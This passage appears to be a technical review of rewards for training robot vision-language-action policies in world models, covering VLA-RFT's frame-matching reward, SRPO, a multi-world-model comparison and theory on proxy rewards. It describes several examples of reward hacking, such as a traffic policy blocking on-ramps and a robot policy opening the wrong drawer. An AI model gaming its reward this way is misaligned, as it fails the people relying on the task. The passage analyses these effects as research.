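| 100 | 13% |

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, trained policies on proxy rewards in five environments. In each, the proxy correlated with the true reward over the states and actions that a starting policy visited, but training left the true reward below that policy's level, which the paper counts as reward hacking. In a traffic simulator, for example, higher average speed went with shorter commutes under ordinary driving. A policy trained to raise average speed made cars block the on-ramps, so the highway flowed freely while everyone behind them waited.

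Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, work out the worst outcome that a given correlation *r* allows:

true gain ≥ r·g − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − g²)

Here *g* is the gain in proxy score, with both gains in standard deviations under the starting policy, and χ² measures how far the new policy's visits to states and actions have shifted from the starting policy's. If each rollout is treated as a single choice, picking the best of 16 gives g = 1.77 and χ² = 16²/31 − 1 ≈ 7.26. With r = 0.5, the bound is 0.88 − 1.76 = −0.88, so a correlation that gives a gain of 0.88 in the normal case is also compatible with a loss of 0.88. In that worst case, true value rises with the proxy until the proxy is about one standard deviation above its average, then drops steeply. The bound doesn't apply if the new policy reaches states or takes actions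 that the starting policy never did.

### Whether training finds a reversal

The theorems prove that reversals exist but don't show how often training reaches one, as Skalse and colleagues stress. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) optimised proxies of varying quality in small simulated environments such as grid worlds. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. Almost any two different rewards are hackable, so a reversal also existed in most of the other experiments, but optimisation didn't lead to a drop. The percentage depends on how they generated the rewards and isn't an estimate for robots.

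A reversal doesn't show that the trained policy is harmful, since both policies in the pair may be better than the one training started from. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) point out that theoretical results that compare a policy only with the best possible one can't distinguish a merely imperfect policy from a damaging one. They therefore also compare the policy with what would happen if nobody deployed an agent. For a robot, the natural comparison is with the imitation-trained policy it had before reinforcement learning.

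Keeping the policy close to that starting point can prevent the damage. When Laidlaw and colleagues penalised shifts in which states and actions the policy visited, the true reward in the traffic simulator ended at −1.15 thousand, compared with −2.28 thousand for the starting policy and −57.38 thousand without a penalty. But they used the true reward to choose the strength of the penalty, so a robot team would need to measure real success to do the same. Penalising only changes in action probabilities failed to beat the starting policy in two of the five environments, because small changes in action can lead to very different states. For example, a gripper that closes slightly early may leave the cup on the floor. GRPO's cap is weaker still because it limits only the size of each update, so the policy can move a long way over many updates.

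The starting policy also affects which reward errors matter. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, proved for a simplified policy that reward errors barely affect training if they concern only outcomes the starting policy almost never produces. The maximum probability those outcomes can have under the starting policy falls exponentially with the length of training.

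They also found that if a policy starts out much more likely to produce mediocre outcomes than good ones, giving partial credit for the mediocre ones can keep it producing them for a long time. Frame matching gives partial credit for near misses, so it may slow a policy's progress towards success.

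## VLA-RFT: a robot policy trained to match logged frames

The most direct evidence on how training with a frame-matching reward works in practice comes from VLA-RFT, which Li and colleagues published in October 2025. They took a policy that had learned by imitation, trained it further on a frame-matching reward, and measured its success in a physics simulator. Average success on LIBERO rose from 86.6% to 91.1%, although the reward didn't include a test of task success.

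### The world model and the starting policy

The world model is small, with 138 million parameters. One encoder turns the start image into a sequence of discrete codes, called tokens, and another does the same for the actions. A 12-layer transformer then predicts the tokens of each following frame, and a decoder turns them into images. Li and colleagues trained the world model for 150,000 steps on eight-frame segments of the LIBERO data.

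Its accuracy scores (PSNR 25.23 dB, SSIM 0.906, LPIPS 0.059) come from segments sampled at random from LIBERO, which also supplied the training data. The test used only logged actions, not the policy's own.

The starting policy is a light version of VLA-Adapter, a VLA policy built on a language model of about half a billion parameters. It takes one camera image as input and was first trained by imitation for 150,000 steps. During reinforcement learning, Li and colleagues froze the vision-language part and updated only the action head, the smaller network that produces the movements.

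The policy, the world model and the reward all rely on the same LIBERO demonstrations. Reinforcement learning therefore added no new robot data, so any gain had to come from using the existing data differently.

### Training settings

The action head uses flow matching, which starts from random numbers and turns them into an action chunk in ten steps. These steps are deterministic, so they don't provide the probabilities that GRPO needs. Li and colleagues add random noise at each step to give it a probability, then average the log-probabilities over the ten steps.

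The policy then minimizes a loss with three terms:

Loss = −E[clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A] + 0.01 · L_imitation − 0.003 · H

Here ρ is the chunk's probability under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy that sampled it, and A is the advantage. Clipping ρ limits the size of each update. L_imitation is the original imitation loss, kept at a low weight to stabilize training. The entropy H measures how random the policy's actions are, so the last term encourages exploration.

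Training lasted 400 steps with a batch size of 16 and 16 rollouts per start frame. If the batch size counts start frames, training used 6,400 starts and the world model generated 102,400 short videos of the policy's actions. The 400 steps were in addition to 150,000 steps of imitation, and each required far more computation than an imitation step because the world model had to generate videos. The two step counts, which Li and colleagues contrast, therefore aren't directly comparable.

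### Success on LIBERO

The success rates, in percent, were:

| Suite | Imitation, 30,000 steps | Imitation, 150,000 steps | After VLA-RFT | Gain over 150,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 82.4 | 88.4 | 94.4 | 6.0 |
| Object | 84.8 | 88.0 | 94.4 | 6.4 |
| Goal | 85.4 | 92.8 | 95.4 | 2.6 |
| Long | 57.2 | 77.2 | 80.2 | 3.0 |
| Average | 77.5 | 86.6 | 91.1 | 4.5 |

The paper's running text gives the final average as 91.3%, but the four suites average 91.1%.

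VLA-RFT cut the failure rate by about half on Spatial and Object, just over a third on Goal, and only 13% on Long. How little time each reward covers may explain part of this pattern. LIBERO runs at 20 actions per second, according to *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* (2026), a study of how test settings affect VLA results. If the rewarded chunks were as long as the world model's training segments, each reward covered about 0.4 seconds. Such a reward can make the next movement more precise, but it doesn't account for problems that an early choice causes much later. These delayed problems may be more common in long tasks.

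The short window also helps because it gives the world model little time to drift and the policy little room to find action sequences that exploit the model's errors. *Towards VLA-Dreamer* (2026), which proposes training a policy in a world model with a goal-image reward, recommends a limited horizon for the same reasons.

Other reinforcement learning methods have produced gains of similar size on LIBERO. Li and colleagues cite VLA-RL, which trained in the physics simulator for 10,000 steps and rose from 76.5% to 81.0%, also a gain of 4.5 points. ARFM, which learns from logged data without a simulator, rose from 88.1% to 92.1% in 40,000 steps. Each method started from a different policy, so these figures don't show which reward is better.

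### Tests with shifted objects and robots

Li and colleagues also tested the policies after shifting the object to pick up in the Object suite, the target in the Goal suite, the robot's starting pose in the Spatial suite, and all three in the Long suite. Each row below averages four results, from two variants of the shift on each of two tasks. The paper gives all distances in centimeters, including ±20 and ±50 for the robot's starting pose.

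| What moved | Size of shift | Imitation policy (%) | VLA-RFT (%) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | ±2.5 | 69.3 | 73.5 | 4.2 |
| Object | ±5 | 48.0 | 52.5 | 4.5 |
| Target | ±2.5 | 74.5 | 79.0 | 4.5 |
| Target | ±5 | 45.5 | 51.5 | 6.0 |
| Robot | ±20 | 73.0 | 76.5 | 3.5 |
| Robot | ±50 | 63.5 | 67.0 | 3.5 |
| All three | ±2.5 / 2.5 / 20 | 63.5 | 70.0 | 6.5 |
| All three | ±5 / 5 / 50 | 34.0 | 37.0 | 3.0 |

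Three of these numbers differ from the paper's summary table. For the larger target shift, the table lists 44.8% for the imitation policy and a gain of 6.7 points, but the four cells average 45.5%, which makes the gain 6.0. For the smaller robot shift, the table lists a gain of 2.5 points, but the success rates differ by 3.5.

Success fell in three of the 32 cells, from 60% to 58% in one with the small object shift, from 46% to 42% in one with the large target shift, and from 64% to 60% in one with the large combined shift. All but one of the reported percentages are even numbers, so each cell probably had about 50 trials. A four-point drop would then be a difference of two trials, so these drops and many of the individual gains may be due to chance. The overall improvement is more convincing, because success rose in the other 29 cells.

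Li and colleagues conclude that VLA-RFT makes the policy more robust. Averaged over all 32 cells, the gain is about 4.5 points, the same as on the standard suites. The fine-tuned policy therefore scores higher than the imitation policy under these shifts, but the shifts lower both policies' scores by about the same amount. Since training started only from logged frames, the policy probably learned to move more precisely in general rather than to handle displaced objects.

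### Three versions of the reward

The reward formula in VLA-RFT's method section compares the predicted frames with the real logged frames, but the 91.1% comes from a version that compares them with a replay of the logged actions. Li and colleagues tested both versions and a third reward that uses no video and measures only the L1 distance between the policy's actions and the logged actions.

| What the reward compares | Average success (%) | Gain |
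|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 86.6 | |
| Policy's actions with logged actions | 87.7 | 1.1 |
| Predicted frames with real logged frames | 87.1 | 0.5 |
| Predicted frames with the replay of the logged actions | 91.1 | 4.5 |

VLA-RFT calls the 1.1-point gain "very limited" but the smaller 0.5-point gain "moderate". Matching real frames, the simplest form of the reward, barely changed the success rate.

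The two video rewards used the same world model and image distances and differed only in the reference. Using a replay of the logged actions in the world model as the reference scored 4 points higher than using the real frames, a larger gap than that between either of the weaker rewards and no reinforcement learning. The replay cancels errors that appear in both videos, so the result suggests that the model's errors hid most of the useful signal when the reference was real.

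### What else could explain the gain

More imitation training is unlikely to explain the gain. Going from 30,000 to 150,000 imitation steps raised average success by 9.1 points, or about 0.03 points per 400 steps. The imitation term in the loss had a weight of only 0.01, so it should have added even less.

Reinforcement learning also added random noise, an entropy term and many small updates, which might have helped under any reward. The action-distance run is a reasonable control for this because it used the same training setup, and it gained only 1.1 points. The run with real frames is a closer control because it also generated and scored video, and it gained 0.5 points. Unless training runs vary a lot by chance, these results show that most of the 4.5-point gain depended on the reward.

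The action-distance run is a weaker control for the claim that predicted video was necessary. VLA-RFT subtracts the group's mean reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so a reward with larger numbers has more weight relative to the imitation and entropy terms. Action distances and image distances have different scales, and part of the gap between 1.1 and 4.5 points could come from the resulting difference in weight.

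The action distance also depends little on where the gripper ends up. LIBERO's actions are mostly small displacements. Suppose one rollout moves 1 mm too far left in its first action and 1 mm too far right in its second, while another moves 1 mm too far left in both. Both then copy the logged actions. Each has a total action error of 2 mm, so the action-distance reward is the same for both. But the first rollout is back on the logged path after two actions, while the second stays 2 mm off. Summed over eight frames, the position error is 1 mm for the first and 15 mm for the second.

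Predicted video would show this difference, because the gripper would appear in the wrong place in every later frame. A much simpler reward could also detect it by adding up the displacements and comparing the gripper's path with the logged path. Li and colleagues didn't test such a reward. If it improved the policy as much as the video reward did, the benefit would come from measuring accumulated errors in the arm's position, and the world model's predictions about objects would have contributed little.

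The replay reward and the action-distance reward are both forms of imitation, because the logged action scores best under each. They differ in how they rank other actions. VLA-RFT's gain shows that ranking actions by predicted video helped the policy more than ranking them by action distance. It doesn't show that the video ranking tracks task success. Staying close to a successful demonstration for 0.4 seconds may help a policy that can already do the task, even if the reward doesn't measure whether the cup is in the gripper.

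A more direct test would compare reward with success among rollouts from the same starting state. Li and colleagues don't report this comparison, although they could have made it in LIBERO's physics simulator. In *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, a survey of 114 methods for judging robot behavior, Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) warn that better policies are not evidence that a reward tracks task fulfillment. A policy's performance also depends on the learning algorithm and the control system.

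### How far the result extends

The result tables give no trial counts, random seeds or error bars. The success rates on the four suites are all multiples of 0.2%, which would fit 500 trials per suite. That many trials would limit the noise from testing, but they wouldn't show how much results vary between training runs. A second run with a different random seed might gain 2 points or 7. The agreement among the 29 improved cells doesn't reduce this uncertainty, because many of those cells are results from the same trained policy.

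Test settings can matter as much as the training method. A VLA policy may execute all or only part of each action chunk before it receives a new camera image. *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* reports that changing the number of executed actions shifted LIBERO success by 7.2 to 14.4 points for the policy π₀.₅ and by 0.6 to 12.8 points for π₀, depending on the suite. On one suite, a third policy, X-VLA, succeeded 58.2% of the time with five executed actions and 91.0% with ten. VLA-RFT's gain is smaller than many of these shifts. Comparing VLA-RFT with its own starting policy is fair if both executed the same number of actions per chunk, but small differences between VLA-RFT and policies from other papers are weak evidence of which policy is better.

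The starting policy already had a success rate of 86.6%. It usually produced a nearly correct chunk, so the reward only had to rank small variations on a working movement. This is close to the favorable case in which the target frames are always near and the demonstration's arm motion also moves the object correctly. *Towards VLA-Dreamer* similarly argues that its reward can be less carefully designed because its policy is already competent and reinforcement learning only has to refine the actions. A policy that fails most of the time would depend much more on how well the reward measures progress with the object.

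Training also stopped early, after only 400 steps at a low learning rate. This kept the policy close to its starting point, where the demonstrations still cover most of what it does. The reported results come only from that point, so they don't show whether success would have kept rising, leveled off or fallen by step 4,000. The theoretical results on imperfect rewards concern this kind of longer optimization.

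All of the tests were in simulation. Real camera footage varies in lighting, reflections and sensor noise, which affect image distances. The replay reward may avoid some of these effects because it compares two videos generated by the world model, but the model would still have to predict real contact well enough for the reward to rank the policy's actions.

Li and colleagues list as a limitation that the policy depends on the quality of the demonstrations, and they suggest using a learned reward model instead. On LIBERO, this may not yet affect the success rate much. The demonstrations complete their tasks, so a policy that copied them perfectly from the same starting states would too, and a policy at 91% can still improve by copying them better. The limitation matters more when the policy has to outperform the demonstrator.

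### Earlier rewards from predicted video

Robots used predicted video to choose actions years before VLA-RFT. In visual foresight, a method from the late 2010s, a person marked a point on an object in the camera image and where that point should end up. The robot sampled many action sequences, used a video model to predict where each would move the point, and carried out the one that brought it closest to the target. Because the method measured distance between positions in the image rather than differences in pixel values, it scored the object's movement directly and avoided much of the bias towards the arm. But someone had to mark the right point for every task.

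VIPER, from 2023, uses a video model as the reward itself. Liang and colleagues class it as expert-video prediction. The video model learns from recordings of experts and then scores how likely each new frame is, given the frames before it:

rₜ = log p(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ)

The agent gets a higher reward when its behavior looks like something an expert might do next. Several routes can score well if the experts used them all, because no single demonstration serves as the reference. But an agent that waits may also get a high reward without making progress, because a scene in which nothing moves is easy to predict.

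### Later work on the same idea

No one seems to have published a replication of VLA-RFT yet, and no later system seems to reuse its replay reward unchanged. At least part of the work should be replicable, because Li and colleagues released the starting policy and the world model for the Spatial suite in October 2025.

Some later systems still train inside generated video but replace the frame-matching reward. *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models* (2026) uses a VLM judge. *WISE* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a learned reward model that scores progress and completion. It also generates each candidate's future twice and drops the whole group if the two sets of rewards rank the candidates too differently or if the candidates' rewards are nearly equal. VLA-RFT has no such filter, so it also learns from groups whose ranking may come from noise in the generated images.

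Qian and colleagues also compare videos, but their reconstruction reward scores executed frames against predicted ones. On a simulated plant-watering task, the policy succeeded 19% of the time before training and 21% after training with a version of the reward based on pixel error. That difference is too small to show a clear effect, and the policy started out much weaker than VLA-RFT's.

With a generated video as the reference, training would not need a logged continuation for every starting point. *SRPO* (2025) tried to generate reference videos for LIBERO tasks with Cosmos-Predict2, a large general video model, without training it on those tasks. The scenes were too inconsistent to be useful, and according to the paper, task-specific training would need too many demonstrations.

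Qiao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Achieve What You Imagined*, had more success with a world-action model, a single network that generates both a video of the task and the actions to carry it out. They noticed that the video often showed a completed task even when the actions failed. Their method feeds the actions into a separate world model and rewards the policy for a low mean squared pixel error between the resulting video and the one it first generated. A second term compares the final predicted frame with a picture of the finished task. Training changes only the action part of the network. If it also changed the video part, the policy might raise its reward by generating videos that match its poor actions.

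This work also includes a real-robot test, which VLA-RFT lacks. Average success on four tasks (closing a laptop, putting a toy duck in a basket, pushing a T-shaped block and stacking cups) rose from 43.4% to 75.1%, so a pixel-based reward can help a policy that initially fails more than half the time. However, the two videos come from different models, so their errors don't cancel as they can in VLA-RFT's replay. The 75.1% also reflects both reward terms, and the goal picture gives the policy information about the finished task that VLA-RFT's short reward window usually leaves out.

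## Experiments that compare frame similarity with other rewards

The three rewards Li and colleagues compared in VLA-RFT all measured closeness to the same demonstrations. Two other studies compared visual similarity with different kinds of reward. Jin and colleagues trained a policy inside learned world models, using a goal-image reward, a learned reward model or a VLM judge. *SRPO* kept the physics simulator and its success test, and used visual similarity only to decide how much credit failed attempts got. Neither study rewarded a policy for matching a logged sequence frame by frame, so their evidence about frame matching is indirect.

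### Seven world models, two tasks and three rewards

Jin and colleagues used two RoboTwin tasks. In Click Bell the robot presses a bell, and in Adjust Bottle it turns a bottle and puts it in position. They collected 3,000 trajectories from two policies of different skill and from the simulator's motion planner, and trained the world models and the learned reward model on them. The starting policy was π₀.₅, fine-tuned by imitation on 1,000 expert trajectories. They then trained it with GRPO, in groups of four rollouts, once for each combination of seven world models, three rewards and two tasks (42 runs), and tested the resulting policies in the physics simulator.

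The learned reward model is an image network that computes a score from the current frame and the written instruction. The VLM judge is Qwen-3.5, which scores a sequence of frames against the instruction and had no extra training on these tasks. The goal-image reward uses LPIPS as its image distance.

The success rates below are percentages, and the three middle rows are averages over the seven world models.

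| Training | Click Bell | Adjust Bottle |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only (the starting policy) | 43.75 | 55.08 |
| World model, VLM judge | 57.6 | 60.3 |
| World model, goal-image reward | 60.7 | 60.9 |
| World model, learned reward model | 63.2 | 62.8 |
| Physics simulator, its own reward | 87.30 | 78.90 |

The goal-image reward added 16.9 points on Click Bell and 5.8 on Adjust Bottle, or 87% and 74% of the learned reward model's gains. Across the 14 combinations of world model and task, it did worse than the learned reward model in 12 but better than the VLM judge in 10. It needed the least preparation because it uses one picture of the finished task instead of a reward model trained on thousands of trajectories. The VLM judge might have done better with some training on the tasks.

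Jin and colleagues say the goal-image reward did worse than the learned reward model because it depends heavily on how well the world model predicts frames, but their results don't fit this explanation well. In the three world models they single out as limited by poor video (OpenSora, IRASim and iVideoGPT), the goal-image reward averaged 52.0% on Click Bell and 59.4% on Adjust Bottle, close to the learned reward model's 54.0% and 59.2%. The gap was wider in the four better models, where the goal-image reward averaged 67.1% and 61.9% and the learned reward model averaged 70.2% and 65.5%. The learned reward model scores the same generated frames, so bad frames probably hurt both rewards.

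The choice of world model affected success more than the choice of reward. With the goal-image reward, success on Click Bell ranged from 50.8% in the worst world model to 72.1% in the best. Within a single world model, success rates with the best and worst of the three rewards differed by an average of 6.5 points. On Adjust Bottle, success varied by 8.0 points across world models and by an average of 4.0 points between rewards.

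All three rewards produced much worse results than training in the physics simulator. But the simulator run had both exact physics and a true success signal, so the study can't separate their effects. Training on the goal-image reward in the physics simulator would have shown how much of the 27-point gap on Click Bell came from the reward.

### One seed and the best checkpoint

Each of the 42 results comes from one training run, so the variation between runs is unknown. Testing adds noise too. Almost all of the success rates are multiples of 1/512, which is consistent with 512 test attempts each and a standard error of about 2 points. If so, the average gaps between the learned reward model and the goal-image reward (2.6 and 2.0 points) are roughly twice what test noise alone would produce. The learned reward model is probably better on these two tasks, but the size of its lead is uncertain,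 and results from two short tasks are weak evidence about other tasks.

Jin and colleagues report the best checkpoint of each run, the saved version of the policy with the highest success rate. This inflates the gains, because the best of several noisy measurements is usually higher than the true success rate. If a policy didn't improve at all, the best of ten checkpoints would still look about 3 points better than the starting policy. The goal-image reward's gain on Adjust Bottle was 2.9 points in OpenSora and 4.1 in RoboScape, so luck could explain much of those gains.

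More seriously, reporting the best checkpoint hides any later decline caused by the policy exploiting the reward. A run that reached 61% success and then fell to 30% would appear in the results as 61%. The published curves of success over training cover only Click Bell under the learned reward model, so they don't show whether success under the goal-image reward later declined. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that policies may have exploited the rewards during training.

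Choosing the best checkpoint also requires a test of true success. A team that trains in a world model because it has no simulator of its task would have to run every checkpoint on the real robot or guess when to stop. The table shows each reward's result at its best checkpoint, so a team without a success test might do considerably worse.

Jin and colleagues ran a small test on a real two-armed robot, which had to lift a bottle. They scored its progress through reaching, grasping and lifting instead of whether it succeeded. The starting policy averaged 10%, and policies trained in two of the world models, WoVR and Ctrl-World, averaged 25% and 30%. The results suggest that some of the training carries over to a real robot, but they come from only ten trials per policy and one policy per world model, and the test didn't compare the rewards.

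### Why agreement between rewards doesn't show calibration

Jin and colleagues also report that rankings under the different rewards agree closely, with Spearman correlations of up to 0.957. A Spearman correlation compares only the order of two sets of scores and equals 1 when the orders are identical. The top two places by success rate were also the same under all three rewards. On Click Bell, WoVR produced the best policy and Ctrl-World the second best, and on Adjust Bottle the order was reversed.

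These correlations don't show that the rewards are accurate, and Jin and colleagues warn that they don't measure calibration. A reward is calibrated if its scores match success rates, so that about 80% of the rollouts with a score of 0.8 succeed. Rank correlation depends only on the order of the scores. If one reward gives three rollouts scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 and another gives them 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, the Spearman correlation between the two rewards is 1, but they can't both be calibrated.

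GRPO doesn't strictly need calibrated rewards. It only needs the better rollouts in a group to score higher, and agreement between rewards doesn't show that they do, either. Two rewards could agree and both be wrong, for example by scoring a rollout in which the gripper hovers just above the bell higher than one in which it presses the bell from an odd angle. Such shared mistakes are likely in a world model because every reward is computed from the same generated frames, including any that show a missed press as a successful one.

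### Similarity as partial credit for failures

SRPO (self-referential policy optimization), a training method, uses visual similarity only to give failed attempts partial credit. It trains in LIBERO's physics simulator, which reports whether each attempt succeeded. With only that signal, every failure in a group gets the same score, even if one robot dropped the cup beside the plate and another never reached the cup. SRPO gives a failure more credit the more it looks like a success.

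V-JEPA 2, a network trained on large amounts of video, first turns the video of each attempt into a list of features. A clustering algorithm then groups the policy's own recent successes at the task, so that different ways of doing it can each have a reference point. For each failed attempt, the method measures the distance *d* to the nearest cluster center. The reward is:

success: g = 1

failure: g = α · φ((d − d̄) / σ)

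Here d̄ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the distances for all failed attempts, φ falls from 1 towards 0 as the distance grows, and α is set to 0.8. The guide to the released code, siiRL's *SRPO Code Implementation Explained*, describes a slightly different version that caps the credit at 0.6 and rescales the distances separately for each task. The closest failure therefore gets about 0.6 and the furthest about 0, whatever their actual distances. If a batch contains no success at a task, the failures at that task get no credit.

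In either version, a failed rollout can never receive a higher reward than a successful one. In the earlier pixel-count example, the successful rollout A would receive 1 and the failed rollout B at most 0.8, whatever the images looked like.

A poor similarity measure can still do some harm by giving the wrong failures high rewards. Suppose a group of eight attempts has one success with a reward of 1 and seven failures with rewards of 0.6, 0.5, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0. The mean is 0.35, so the success has an advantage of +0.65, but the top two failures also have advantages of +0.25 and +0.15. The update makes both failures more likely, so the policy learns something useless if they only looked like near misses.

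The method raised average success on LIBERO from 48.9% to 99.2%, starting from a policy trained on one demonstration per task and taking 59 to 219 training steps, depending on the suite. But during those steps, the policy trained on true success in an exact simulator. The result shows that similarity can speed up training on success, and provides little evidence about training on similarity alone.

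### An offline test on 1,000 trajectories

To justify the choice of V-JEPA 2, the researchers compared three ways of measuring progress: raw pixels, the features of ImageBind (a general-purpose model of images and other media) and the features of V-JEPA 2. They used 700 successful and 300 failed trajectories from simulated and real tasks, with changes in camera angle, lighting and background. They evaluated each method on five metrics, all of which are better when higher. Two metrics use only the successful trajectories and measure how steadily the progress score rises over time. The other three compare the final scores of successes and failures.

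| Measure | Pixels | ImageBind | V-JEPA 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation between score and frame number | 0.125 | 0.957 | 0.998 |
| Share of steps at which the score rises | 0.498 | 0.837 | 0.992 |
| Maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between the two distributions of final scores | 0.274 | 0.356 | 0.615 |
| Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and about 0.69 for distributions that don't overlap | 0.548 | 0.408 | 0.572 |
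| Gap between the two means, in standard deviations | 2.1 | 18.1 | 188.8 |

Several features of the test exaggerate the difference between the rewards. The pixel score looks almost useless on the first two measures. It rises at about half of the steps, as a random sequence would.

The researchers hand-picked the 700 successes for steady progress and left out runs in which, for example, the robot dropped an object and had to retrieve it. Progress in these videos closely tracks time, so any score that rises smoothly with time does well. A policy in training often hesitates or loses progress, and these two measures don't test how the scores handle such runs.

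The three scores also differ in what they compare. The pixel score compares each single frame with the final frame of the same video, using L1. The two feature scores compare a growing clip of the video (frames 1 to 10, then 1 to 11, and so on) with the whole video. A longer clip shares more frames with the whole video, so the distance tends to shrink as the clip grows, whether or not the features capture progress. Some of the gap between 0.125 and 0.957 therefore probably comes from comparing clips instead of single frames. A pixel score computed on growing clips would have been a fairer baseline.

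A score can also have a low rank correlation with time and still identify the end of a task. The paper reports that pixel scores tend to jump only in the last few frames. In a 100-frame video, a hypothetical score that is pure noise for 95 frames and then climbs above all its earlier values over the last five would have an average rank correlation with time of only about 0.14, and it would rise at about 53% of the steps. Those figures are close to the pixel score's, but the hypothetical score would identify the finished state perfectly.

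The pixel score does better on the separation measures. On JS divergence, it beats ImageBind by 0.548 to 0.408 and comes close to V-JEPA 2. Its gap of 2.1 standard deviations between successes and failures is also large. If the scores were normally distributed with equal spread, a random success would outscore a random failure about 93% of the time. Liu, Zhang and colleagues found that similarity to a goal did no better than chance at scoring successes above failures.

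The difference may arise partly because the SRPO test compares each success with its own ending but compares each failure with successes from other runs. The last part of a successful video nearly always resembles its own ending most, so successes finish at or near the maximum score by construction. This probably also explains the gap of 188.8 standard deviations for V-JEPA 2, since a gap measured in standard deviations becomes very large when scores within each group hardly vary. A test of whether the reward can distinguish success from failure would have to score every video in the same way, without using information about which ones succeeded.

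The researchers repeated the test on five real-robot tasks using only V-JEPA 2 features and found an average rank correlation of 0.989. The original paper reports 30 successes and 20 failures for each task, while the *SRPO* supplement published with the conference version reports 700 and 300. Both give identical scores, so one of the descriptions must be wrong.

### Training with each similarity measure

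The researchers also trained policies with each of the three measures. The policy with pixel-based credit improved slowly, which they attribute to the reward's reliance on the final frame and its sensitivity to small image changes. The policy with ImageBind improved faster at first but levelled off at around 85% success, and the one with V-JEPA 2 did best.

In all three runs, the simulator identified the successes and gave them full reward, and similarity was used only to set the reward for each failure. The comparison therefore shows that V-JEPA 2 features rank failures more usefully than pixels do, but it doesn't show whether a policy could learn from pixel similarity without success labels. None of the five offline measures tests how failures rank against each other, because two leave failures out and the other three compare them with successes. This may be why training with ImageBind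 stalled despite a rank correlation of 0.957.

Another experiment comes closer to frame matching because its reference for each task in the Object suite is a fixed set of 50 expert demonstrations rather than the policy's own successes. At first the policy learned only slightly more slowly than with full SRPO and clearly faster than with a success-only reward, but later it levelled off. After almost 1.4 times as many training steps, it was still below full SRPO, and the policy with the success-only reward had caught up.

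According to the paper, the plateau occurs because fixed references can't give useful credit to the new kinds of attempts a policy makes as it improves. This fits the earlier argument about alternative routes. VLA-RFT's short training may have ended before a similar plateau could appear. SRPO's version compared features of whole videos and always gave successes full reward, two protections that frame matching lacks.

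Training was slowest when α, the weight on similarity, was 0, and it improved steadily as α rose to 0.8. At α = 1.0, where a failure can earn almost as much reward as a success, training was slightly worse than at 0.8. Keeping a clear gap between the rewards for the most convincing failure and a real success helped even with the best of the three similarity measures.

### How a poor offline score can go with useful training

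In SRPO's offline test, pixel similarity looked close to random, but in the study by Jin and colleagues, a similarity reward with no success labels brought policies within 3 points of those trained on a learned reward model. The results differ partly because the studies used different metrics and tasks. SRPO's baseline was L1, while Jin and colleagues' goal-image reward used LPIPS, whose features are less sensitive to small pixel changes. Pressing a bell is a short task that is almost done once the gripper is in the right place, so a bias towards the arm does little harm. SRPO found that pixel scores did badly on long tasks with several parts, where the final image gives little guidance at the start.

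Noise in a reward can also average out over training. Suppose a reward gives 1 to 80% of successes and 30% of failures, and 0 to the rest. The average reward is then 0.5 higher for a success than for a failure, compared with 1 higher under a perfect reward. If GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, its average update points in the same direction as it would under the perfect reward but is half as strong. The policy still learns, but more slowly and with more noise. Jin and colleagues' starting policies were suited to learning from a noisy reward. They had success rates of 44% and 55%, at which about 87% of groups of four contain both a success and a failure for the reward to distinguish.

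Coming close to the learned reward model was also an easy standard to meet, because that model achieved only 45% of the simulator's gain on Click Bell and 33% on Adjust Bottle. If errors in the world models limited every policy, even a much better reward would have shown little advantage.

The averaging argument holds only if the 30% of failures that earn a reward are a random selection, so that they only add noise. If they are all of one kind, such as hovering above the bell, the policy can learn to produce that kind. *CriticHack* (2026) demonstrates this with Robometer, a learned reward model for robots. During training, a policy's success rate at opening a drawer rose by 10.2 percentage points, and Robometer scored successes above failures, but the policy increasingly acted on the wrong object.

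This can happen because training makes any outcome that scores above average more common, including some failures. Suppose that 60% of attempts miss everything and score 0.1, 20% open the wrong drawer and score 0.5, and 20% open the right one and score 0.8. The average score is 0.32, so opening either drawer has a positive advantage, and training increases both successes and wrong-drawer openings while reducing misses. A frame-matching reward could likewise increase the share of rollouts that copy the logged arm movement but miss the object, if the policy's other failures look even less like the log.

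Training with the goal-image reward improved on the starting policy in all 14 runs, but Jin and colleagues do not break down the failures, so the policy may have learned some ways of failing that score well along with the task.

Some offline tests do predict how quickly a policy will learn. *Robometer* (2026) reports training policies on two LIBERO tasks with several versions of its reward model, and the policies learned faster with the versions that had better offline scores. The experiment compared speed and not final success, because the team chose tasks that policies trained with a success-only reward eventually solve almost every time.

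*Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models* tested a VLM judge and Robometer on about 10,000 simulator rollouts for each of four LIBERO suites, with each rollout labelled as a true success or failure. Both did poorly on the Goal suite, where reinforcement learning also produced the smallest gain. The paper attributes the small gain to the reward, but with only four suites the match could be a coincidence. This offline test is much closer to what GRPO does than SRPO's progress curves are, because it measures how well the reward separates successes from failures in ordinary rollouts. The *CriticHack* result shows that the test should also score each type of failure separately, because a reward can do well overall and still favor one particular mistake.

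## Whether a world model's picture accuracy predicts task success

In the reward comparison by Jin and colleagues, the choice of world model affected success more than the choice of reward did. A team would therefore want to know which world model will produce a good policy before training anything. Model accuracy is the easiest thing to check. A frame-matching reward depends on that accuracy but isn't the same thing.

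A world model with more accurate pictures can give worse rewards. Suppose one model makes every pixel 0.05 too bright but always shows the right outcome. Its mean squared error is 0.0025, which is a PSNR of 26.0 dB. Another model is perfect except that it shows a missed object as grasped. If the object is 12 by 12 pixels in a 224 by 224 frame, 288 pixels are wrong by 0.5 (144 where the object is shown and 144 where it should be), and the PSNR is 28.4 dB. The second model has the higher PSNR, but the first is much better for training. The first model's brightness error cancels when the reference is a replay of the logged actions, whereas the second model rewards the policy for missing the object.

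The studies below compare many world models to find out how often picture quality and usefulness come apart in practice.

### A strong correlation, partly built into the score

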